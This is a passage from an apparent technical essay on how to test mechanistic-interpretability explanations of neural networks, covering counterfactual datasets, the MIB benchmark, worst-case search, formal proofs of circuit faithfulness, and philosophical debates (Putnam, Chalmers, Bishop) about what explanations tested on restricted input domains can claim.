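| Nothing that affects the output | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

With (4, 5, 6) as the source, the first three explanations would all predict 12, so the result could not distinguish them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their lists of people and foods so that each possible mechanism would produce a different answer.

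Trained networks rarely match any explanation perfectly, so one pair is not enough. The investigator can collect many discriminating pairs and count how often the network's output matches each rival explanation's prediction. In the two-input puzzle with 1% disagreement, the overall scores are 100% for X₁ and 99% for X₂, a gap that noise in a real network could easily hide. On the discriminating pairs alone, the scores are 100% and 0%.

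This method excludes only the rivals that someone has thought of. For example, an investigator who lists only "copy X₁" and "copy X₂" would stop after running the network on (0,1), but that run doesn't rule out X₁ AND X₂.

### Datasets built to separate variables

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle in a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing methods that locate circuits and variables in language models. Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, altered versions of the prompt that serve as sources. Mueller and colleagues argue that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, replacing a name in the sentence about Mary and John with a random one tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

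For multiple-choice questions, *MIB* hypothesizes that a model first works out the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter. Testing this requires sources in which both the correct position and the letters differ from the base. Suppose the base has options A to D and the fourth is correct, while the source has options J to M and the second is correct. Swapping the position should produce B, the second letter in the base. Swapping the letter should produce K, and a swap with no effect would leave the answer at D. If the source also used the letters A to D, the first two predictions would both be B.

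In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions DAS found for the position variable had an average IIA of 77% across layers and 91% in the best layer. Replacing the whole activation vector, which also moves any letter information, gave 46% and 68%. The counterfactuals therefore distinguish a method that isolates the position from one that transfers everything.

For two-digit addition, the variable is the carry. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the swap should change the carry from 1 to 0 and the answer from 42 to 32. If the source is chosen at random, the carry stays the same about half the time, and in those cases a location with no influence on the output passes. Half of the sources are therefore chosen to require a change. In one example, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. The tens digits are the same and only the carry differs, so the swap should change the answer from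 92 to 82.

That pair has its own weakness. Because 11 + 71 is also 82, a location that held the complete answer would pass, as would one that held only the carry. The random sources distinguish the two. With 30 + 47 as the source, a location that held the complete answer would give 77, while the carry hypothesis predicts 32. Each kind of counterfactual rules out a rival explanation that the other does not, which is a good reason to use both and report their scores separately.

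On the mixture, a location with no influence would score about 25%. The best scores were 65% for Llama and 44% for the smaller Gemma-2 model. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance and the Llama results as faint signs of success. The models may not use a carry variable, or they may store it in a way these methods can't find.

In the questions about cities, half of the base prompts ask about the attribute the investigator swaps, and half ask about a different one. The swap should change the answer only in the first group. An alignment with no effect can't do well in both groups, though it could do well in a test confined to English-speaking cities. For the Mary and John task, the private test set uses names and objects absent from the public data, a precaution similar to the disjoint-names test on Pythia.

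*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Its test sets vary widely in size. The private set for the Mary and John task has 1,000 prompts, so a perfect score on independent trials would put the error rate below 0.3%. The private set for multiple-choice questions has 50, so a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 6%.

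One team resampled the data used to find circuits and saw that some connections appeared to help the model in some samples and hurt it in others. The team filtered out these connections, and its circuits were among the closest to the full models' behaviour. In the part of the competition about locating variables, the gains came partly from non-linear alignments. It is hard to know how much of that improvement reflects the trained network without a comparison with randomly initialised models.

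The benchmark takes the simple model as given and tests where its variables are in the network. It also leaves out any pair of base and source prompts if the network answers either one incorrectly. A high score therefore supports an explanation only on inputs the network answers correctly, and only over the rival explanations that the counterfactuals were built to distinguish from it.

### Searching for the worst case

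An investigator can look for inputs on which the explanation fails as badly as possible, instead of anticipating every rival explanation. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for circuits by comparing a million pairs of sentences. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* similarly proposed choosing, from all the swaps an explanation permits, the ones that make it look worst.

Letting the investigator choose a different swap for each input exposes the cancellation in both examples. In the XOR case, a suitable first bit makes every answer wrong, raising the average error from 0.5 to 1. In the addition example, always replacing the last number with 1 raises it from 2 to 3. A correct explanation would not be penalized, because every permitted swap would leave the output unchanged. A reply from the post's side agreed that this would prevent cancellation but warned that a maximum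 varies less smoothly than an average and gives less information about how wrong an explanation is. An explanation with one rare exception could look as bad as one that is wrong everywhere, so it makes sense to report both the average and the maximum.

Chan and colleagues also recommend some form of adversarial validation, in which someone tries to make a false explanation pass or a supposedly good one fail. They came to this view after studying a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. Their broad account of that network held up, but some of their more detailed claims did not, and they sometimes misjudged how well they understood it.

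One failure on an ordinary input shows that an explanation has an exception. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, because the search may have tested the wrong cases or the domain may contain no failures, as in the two-input puzzle.

### Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input

A good explanation should also help predict what a network will do in unfamiliar conditions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. They used explanations found on familiar prompts to predict whether the model would answer correctly after a change in language, wording, spelling or format.

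Their main method is counterfactual simulation. For each new prompt, they take the activations that should hold the key variable and insert them into runs on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the outputs change as the simple model predicts, the new prompt has probably produced a usable value of the variable, and they predict a correct answer. Otherwise, they predict a mistake.

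The researchers measured success by the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. When they changed the language of the names in the Mary and John task, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, while the model's confidence scored at most 0.767. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings.

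Another task asks whether an item's price lies within a given range. On familiar prompts, a classifier trained on the activations at the last word of the prompt scored 0.955, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the researchers changed the currency from dollars to lira, the classifier fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have ranked the less robust method first.

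Huang and colleagues also found that explanations with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some activations in early layers had a strong causal effect but predicted poorly. They think the model easily computes the variables those activations encode, whether or not it then answers correctly. When two locations have a similar IIA, they suggest choosing between them by how well each one predicts, which is useful when several candidates have nearly perfect scores.

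The benefit depends on having a reasonably complete explanation. On a broad exam covering subjects from law to algebra, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than the model's confidence on familiar prompts, probably because the questions share little except their multiple-choice format. The method also predicts only whether an answer is right, not how the model computes it. New inputs can show that an explanation names the wrong one of two variables only if the two no longer vary together on those inputs. Changing the currency sign, for example, wouldn't reveal the mistake if both quantities still rose and fell together.

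### Proofs that cover every input

For small networks, a proof can replace sampling. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 16.8 million possible sequences, few enough to run them all. The researchers asked how much of this computation they could avoid by using an explanation of how a network works, while still guaranteeing a minimum accuracy across all the sequences.

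Their explanation was that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. To turn this into a proof, they set everything the explanation leaves out to the values that would hurt performance most. If the network still gives the right answer in this worst case, it must also do so in the real case. With this method, a poor explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

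| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

Running the network on every sequence gives the best guarantee but requires no understanding of the network. A guarantee is therefore evidence for an explanation only when the proof is also short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

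This kind of proof would expose the error in the two-input puzzle even if the domain contained only (0,0) and (1,1). The wrong explanation leaves out X₁, so the proof would have to let X₁ take its worst value independently of X₂. The network would then always give the wrong answer, and the guaranteed accuracy would be 0%. With the right explanation, X₂ could take any value without affecting the output, and the guaranteed accuracy would be 100%.

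But correct explanations can also produce weak guarantees. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately, each simplification caused only a small error. The proof had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee useless. In the real network the errors mostly did not combine, but the researchers could not find a short argument showing why. Their network had only one layer, and this obstacle is likely to be greater in networks with many.

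In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's outputs stay within a fixed distance of the full network's for every input in a continuous region. The region consists of all small changes to a chosen set of images. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use existing verification software to check that the two outputs never differ by more than the permitted amount.

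They compared this with searches that checked agreement only on sampled images, using four small vision models. Depending on the model, 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed faithful throughout the region. The proved circuits were faithful by construction and only slightly larger. On one common image dataset, they averaged 19.2 components, compared with 16.5 for the circuits found by sampling. Finding each proved circuit took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling.

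The circuit an investigator finds also depends on the values they substitute for the rest of the network. Hadad and colleagues tested this choice separately by requiring a circuit to remain faithful for any values the rest of the network takes across a region of inputs. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting the rest to zero or to its average met this condition.

These guarantees hold only within the chosen regions, and current verification software can't handle the largest models. Even when a circuit is proved faithful on every input, a different circuit may be faithful too. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with two binary inputs and six components. The XOR of the components' values equals the second input. One component alone computes this output for all four input combinations. Two of the others also compute it together, but neither does alone. A proof that either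 circuit is faithful would be valid, but it would not show that the other was wrong.

### What to report

A score means little unless the reader knows the domain of inputs it was measured on. A report should describe how the investigator chose the inputs and which ones they excluded, such as prompts the model answered incorrectly. It should also give the number of distinct inputs and the number of pairs, and state whether the search for an alignment used any of the test inputs.

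Investigators also need to state which parts of the network they changed in each intervention, where the inserted values came from, and what happened to everything outside the explanation. In the two-input puzzle, testing every value of X₃ is a very different experiment from testing X₁ and X₂ separately, although both could yield a score of 100%.

Finally, a report should show which rivals the test could have excluded by giving, for each rival, the number of discriminating pairs and the score on those pairs. For the original puzzle, the entry for X₂ against X₁ would be zero pairs and no score, so a reader would see that the 100% had no bearing on that choice.

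Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar proposal in the language of causal inference. They want researchers to specify the exact quantity a study measures, the class of interventions it uses and the explanations that can't be distinguished using its evidence. In a pilot study, they examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. In a typical case, researchers show that changing some components changes the output, then say they have discovered "the" circuit for a behaviour. The figure is approximate because few papers define their claims precisely, so Joshi and colleagues had to infer the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

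## What an explanation tested on few inputs may claim

If an investigator runs the two-input network only on (0,0) and (1,1), two explanations score perfectly, one in which the output copies X₁ and one in which it copies X₂. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such a score supports a claim about how the network works, a claim about how it works on similar inputs, or only a claim that the explanation is useful. One way to compare these positions is to ask whether they justify a prediction about the untested input (1,0). The network outputs 1 on that input because it copies X₁, but the explanation that it copies X₂ predicts 0.

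### Explanations as claims about the mechanism

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* holds that an explanation is about how the network computes. According to the wrong explanation, X₂ sets X₃. This is false even while the network is processing (0,0), because changing X₂ then would leave X₃ at 0. The paper's main objection is therefore that a valid abstraction can give a false picture of the mechanism, not that it offers no guarantee about untested inputs.

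Systems can compute differently even when their outputs agree on every possible input. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) describes two machines that output zero whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. Most people would say that the first machine doesn't test for primes, although no output could show this.

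Such differences can also be measured. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes networks built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list first and others count, but all were at least 96% accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity of their internal activations was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

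It is harder to define faithfulness to a mechanism in a way that rules out the X₂ explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate values also match at each layer. But it defines the match over a distribution of data. In the puzzle, the explanation's intermediate variable and X₃ are both 0 on (0,0) and both 1 on (1,1). The wrong explanation is therefore perfectly faithful by this definition until the distribution includes an input such as (1,0), where the explanation gives 0 and X₃ is 1. The post's author wants the explanation to match what each value *depends on*, and comparing values on two inputs can't establish that.

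On this view, an explanation implies a prediction for every input the network can receive. The two tests support the X₁ and X₂ explanations equally, so they don't justify either one's prediction for (1,0). The author's standard specifies what would make an explanation true, but an investigator still needs other evidence, such as the network's weights, to find out whether a given explanation is true.

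### Explanations that carry a condition

The commenter who wanted to attach the condition "X₁ = X₂" to the X₂ explanation argued that networks sometimes learn rules that work on nearly all the inputs they normally receive but fail on some that are easy to construct. If we accepted only explanations that hold on every input, we might be unable to explain what such a network usually does. The commenter would therefore allow explanations that hold on a narrow set of inputs, as long as they specify that set.

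The author answered that the condition rescues the predictions but not the account of the mechanism.

Both sides are right about some cases. Suppose a network adds two numbers correctly up to 1,000 and does something else with larger ones. "It adds, for numbers up to 1,000" is a true description of the mechanism, and would be false without the condition. Suppose another network labels a sentence as a question whenever it ends in a question mark. An investigator who tests it only on carefully punctuated text might conclude that it recognises questions by their grammar. Adding "in carefully punctuated text" makes all the explanation's predictions correct, but grammar plays no part in what the network does. The condition in the first example states where the mechanism stops working, while the one in the second only excludes the inputs that would expose the mistake. The condition "X₁ = X₂" does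 the same for the explanation that names X₂.

McDonald's *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* gives a more general, philosophical defence of attaching conditions to causal explanations. McDonald argues that a causal model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities, which anyone using the model should specify. In one example, a pigeon named Alice pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. "If the chip were red, Alice would peck" is true if we consider only the colours the factory makes, because any red chip there is scarlet, but false if the chip could be any colour. On this account, even the correct explanation of the two-input network relies on a space of possibilities in which X₁ and X₂ can differ.

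But McDonald also shows that a narrow space can make an irrelevant factor count as a cause. Suppose the Queen asks the Prince to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant dies. The greenhouse is unlocked only during the twenty minutes when biscuits are available, and the biscuits are too far from it for him to do both. If his only options are eating biscuits and watering the plant, a model in which eating biscuits kills the plant is accurate. McDonald considers this a problem for theories that count something as a cause whenever it is a cause in at least one suitable model. X₂ is like eating the biscuits, because it always accompanies the real cause on the tested inputs.

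Another of McDonald's examples suggests a better way to use the condition. Two lamps share a switch that can send current to only one of them at a time. As long as that wiring is fixed, "lamp 1 is on" and "lamp 2 is on" have to be values of a single variable. If someone could add a second wire, the two statements would have to be values of separate variables. By the same reasoning, if X₁ and X₂ can't differ, the explanation should treat them as one variable. The claim "When X₁ = X₂, their shared value determines X₃" is true, and the post's objection would not apply to it, but "When X₁ = X₂, X₂ determines X₃" is still wrong about the cause.

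Neither version justifies a prediction about (1,0), because that input doesn't meet the condition. This is the safest of the three positions, but anyone who relies on the explanation has to check the condition for each new input. The check is easy with two binary inputs. In a language model, investigators usually don't know which properties their test prompts happened to share, so they can only state a condition like "on prompts from this template". They may be unable to tell whether a new prompt differs in a way that matters.

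### Keeping several explanations

After finding tens of thousands of explanations for one small network, Méloux and colleagues considered whether researchers need a single correct one. The pragmatic alternative is to keep every explanation that is useful for prediction or control. In the two-input network, someone who wants to control the output by forcing X₃ to a chosen value can use either explanation, because both correctly predict the result.

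*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defends a related view, questioning the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules. No single level is the real mechanism, and which one matters most depends on what the researcher wants to know. Williams and colleagues would therefore judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

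This is a good argument for accepting descriptions at different levels, because they can all be true together. An account of the heart as a pump doesn't conflict with an account of its cells. But the X₁ and X₂ explanations are at the same level, and they disagree about what happens when only one input changes. Williams and colleagues' proposed standard would also count against the X₂ explanation as soon as someone tried to control the output by changing X₂. They recommend studying unusual cases and patterns of breakdown to distinguish between algorithms, and (1,0) is such a case.

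A pragmatist could reply that on the restricted domain there is only one explanation, written in two ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. On (0,0) and (1,1), any network that copies X₁ also copies X₂, so the two interpretations are equivalent there, though not on all four inputs. The reply is consistent, but someone who accepts it can't use the explanation to claim that X₂ matters and X₁ doesn't.

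An investigator who keeps several explanations can predict the output only for inputs where they all agree, and the four functions that fit the two tested inputs give different outputs for (1,0). Preferring the simplest explanation would eliminate AND and OR, but "copy X₁" and "copy X₂" are equally simple and give opposite outputs for that input.

### Putnam's rock

Philosophers met the same problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state follows which. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, a rock would have a mind, and Putnam took this as a reason to reject that theory.

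Chalmers sets out the argument using an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside influences such as radiation constantly alter the rock, so it is never in the same physical state twice. We can therefore group the states it passes through in each minute and label the groups s₁ to s₇. Let *a* mean "in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and *b* mean "in s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through *a b a b a b a*, which matches the automaton's A B A B A B A. The same method works for any object that never repeats a state and any automaton without inputs.

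Chalmers replies that this reproduces only a trace of the automaton, the sequence of states in one run. Suppose the automaton also has the rule "C leads to D". To implement the automaton, the rock would need a state corresponding to C from which it *would* go to D, even if it never enters that state. If we read the rules only as statements about what happened, the rule for C is trivially true because the rock was never in C. Chalmers requires the rules to hold also for cases that don't arise. They must also hold reliably, so that a slight change in the surroundings wouldn't have produced a different sequence.

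He then shows that automata without inputs are still too easy to implement. An object needs only a reliable clock and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Adding inputs makes the requirement stricter, because it also covers how a system would respond to inputs it never receives. But an object that has a dial and records all its inputs implements every automaton that shares its input-output behaviour. By this standard, the machine that always outputs zero would count as testing for primes if it also had a dial and recorded its inputs.

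Chalmers therefore moves to automata whose states have several components, each corresponding to a separate region of the physical system. The system must respond correctly to every combination of component values. He says the key requirement is that "the parts of an internal state are independently variable". Contrived implementations remain logically possible, but they grow enormously. One with three components would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as large after 100 steps. He concludes that no realistic system could qualify in this way, but considers the definition imperfect because it doesn't exclude such cases in principle.

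### How a restricted domain removes the missing cases

We can apply Chalmers's requirement to the claim that X₂ sets X₃ in the two-input network:

1. With no restriction, X₃ must equal X₂ on all four combinations of inputs. It doesn't on (0,1) or (1,0), so the network fails to implement the X₂ explanation.
2. Restricting the domain to (0,0) and (1,1) removes both failures. The rules for the two missing combinations now hold only in the trivial sense in which the rock obeys the rule for C.
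3. X₁ and X₂ can no longer vary independently. They behave like a single component with two states, and an investigator can label it "X₂" as freely as Putnam can label the odd-numbered minutes *a*.

The test of the network is still stronger than Putnam's argument, because forcing X₃ to a value creates combinations of values that never occur in a normal run. The claim that X₃ sets the output therefore has the kind of support that Chalmers requires, but the claim that X₂ sets X₃ does not.

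Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, shows what happens when the input is completely fixed. The example is a machine described by Alan Turing, a wheel with three positions that advances one position every second unless a brake is on. If the brake stays off for seven steps, the wheel goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. A counter that goes from 1 to 7 can imitate the wheel if we match counts 1, 4 and 7 to position 1, counts 2 and 5 to position 2, and counts 3 and 6 to position 3. With the brake on, the wheel would stay where it was while the counter continued, so the same matching would give the wrong position. This failure corresponds to (1,0) in the puzzle.

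Bishop uses this collapse to argue against Chalmers. Bishop imagines a supposedly conscious robot looking at a red square. Someone deletes, one by one, the parts of its program that this unchanging input never activates, until only a fixed sequence of steps is left. Bishop finds it implausible that removing steps the robot was never going to take could change its experience, and concludes that cases that never occur can't matter to experience.

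Bishop's argument doesn't carry over to explanations of behaviour, whether or not it is right about consciousness. The original robot could respond to a blue square, but the clockwork one couldn't. To predict what the original robot will do when the square changes, we need to know about the parts that Bishop removes.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) keeps Chalmers's emphasis on unrealised cases but relates it to interventions. It distinguishes interpretation, the labels an observer gives to a system's states, from implementation, which depends on how those states affect later ones "under relevant interventions and perturbations". In the two-input network, the effect of X₃ on the output belongs to the implementation. Describing X₃ as "the value of X₂" is only a label on the restricted domain, but it becomes a testable claim,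 and a false one, if the relevant interventions include changing X₂ alone. The distinction is useful, but applying it requires deciding which interventions are relevant.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses causal abstraction to make Chalmers's account more precise. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after a translation that redescribes the system in different variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the translation, nearly every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. In the paper, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this permissive definition but deny that every true claim about implementation is a good explanation.

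Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the difference with the equality task that the hand-built network performs, where the answer is yes if both pairs of symbols match or neither does. The natural algorithm compares the symbols in each pair and then compares the two results. Another circuit computes the final answer directly from all four symbols, and separately records whether the first pair matches. With a suitable translation, the natural algorithm is an abstraction of this circuit too. But changing the algorithm's result for the second pair may then correspond to rewriting part of the mechanism that computes the circuit's final answer. Many people would say that the circuit doesn't really use the natural algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation. They accept that the circuit implements the algorithm because the translation still gives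 full control over the circuit, with a known operation for each intervention in the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give three reasons for wanting more than this. We observe only a small sample of a system's behaviour, we often want to know how it will behave after further training, and most tasks have no precise boundary. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, and we conclude that the child has learned the natural algorithm. We would then expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child failed, Geiger et al. would conclude that the original test had missed the ability it was meant to measure, and that the child's internal state represented at best "sameness within some limited domain". An investigator who sees the two-input network output 1 on (1,0) should likewise weaken the claim "X₃ carries the value of X₂" to "X₃ carries the value of X₂ when X₁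 is the same".

They argue that an explanation is more likely to predict behaviour on new inputs if its variables are ones the system uses and not products of a contrived translation. They also suggest that simple, general algorithms are often good guides, because learning systems tend to find compact solutions. Neither consideration helps in the puzzle, because X₃ is a single variable that the network plainly uses, the alignment needs no translation, and copying X₂ is as simple as copying X₁. Knowing how the network was trained might not help either. If X₁ and X₂ always agreed in the training data, a network that copied either one would have made the same errors.

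On this account, too, two perfect results don't justify a prediction about (1,0). The weights would justify predicting 1, because X₂ has no connection to X₃. The score of 100% wouldn't add to that evidence, since the explanation that predicts 0 has the same score.
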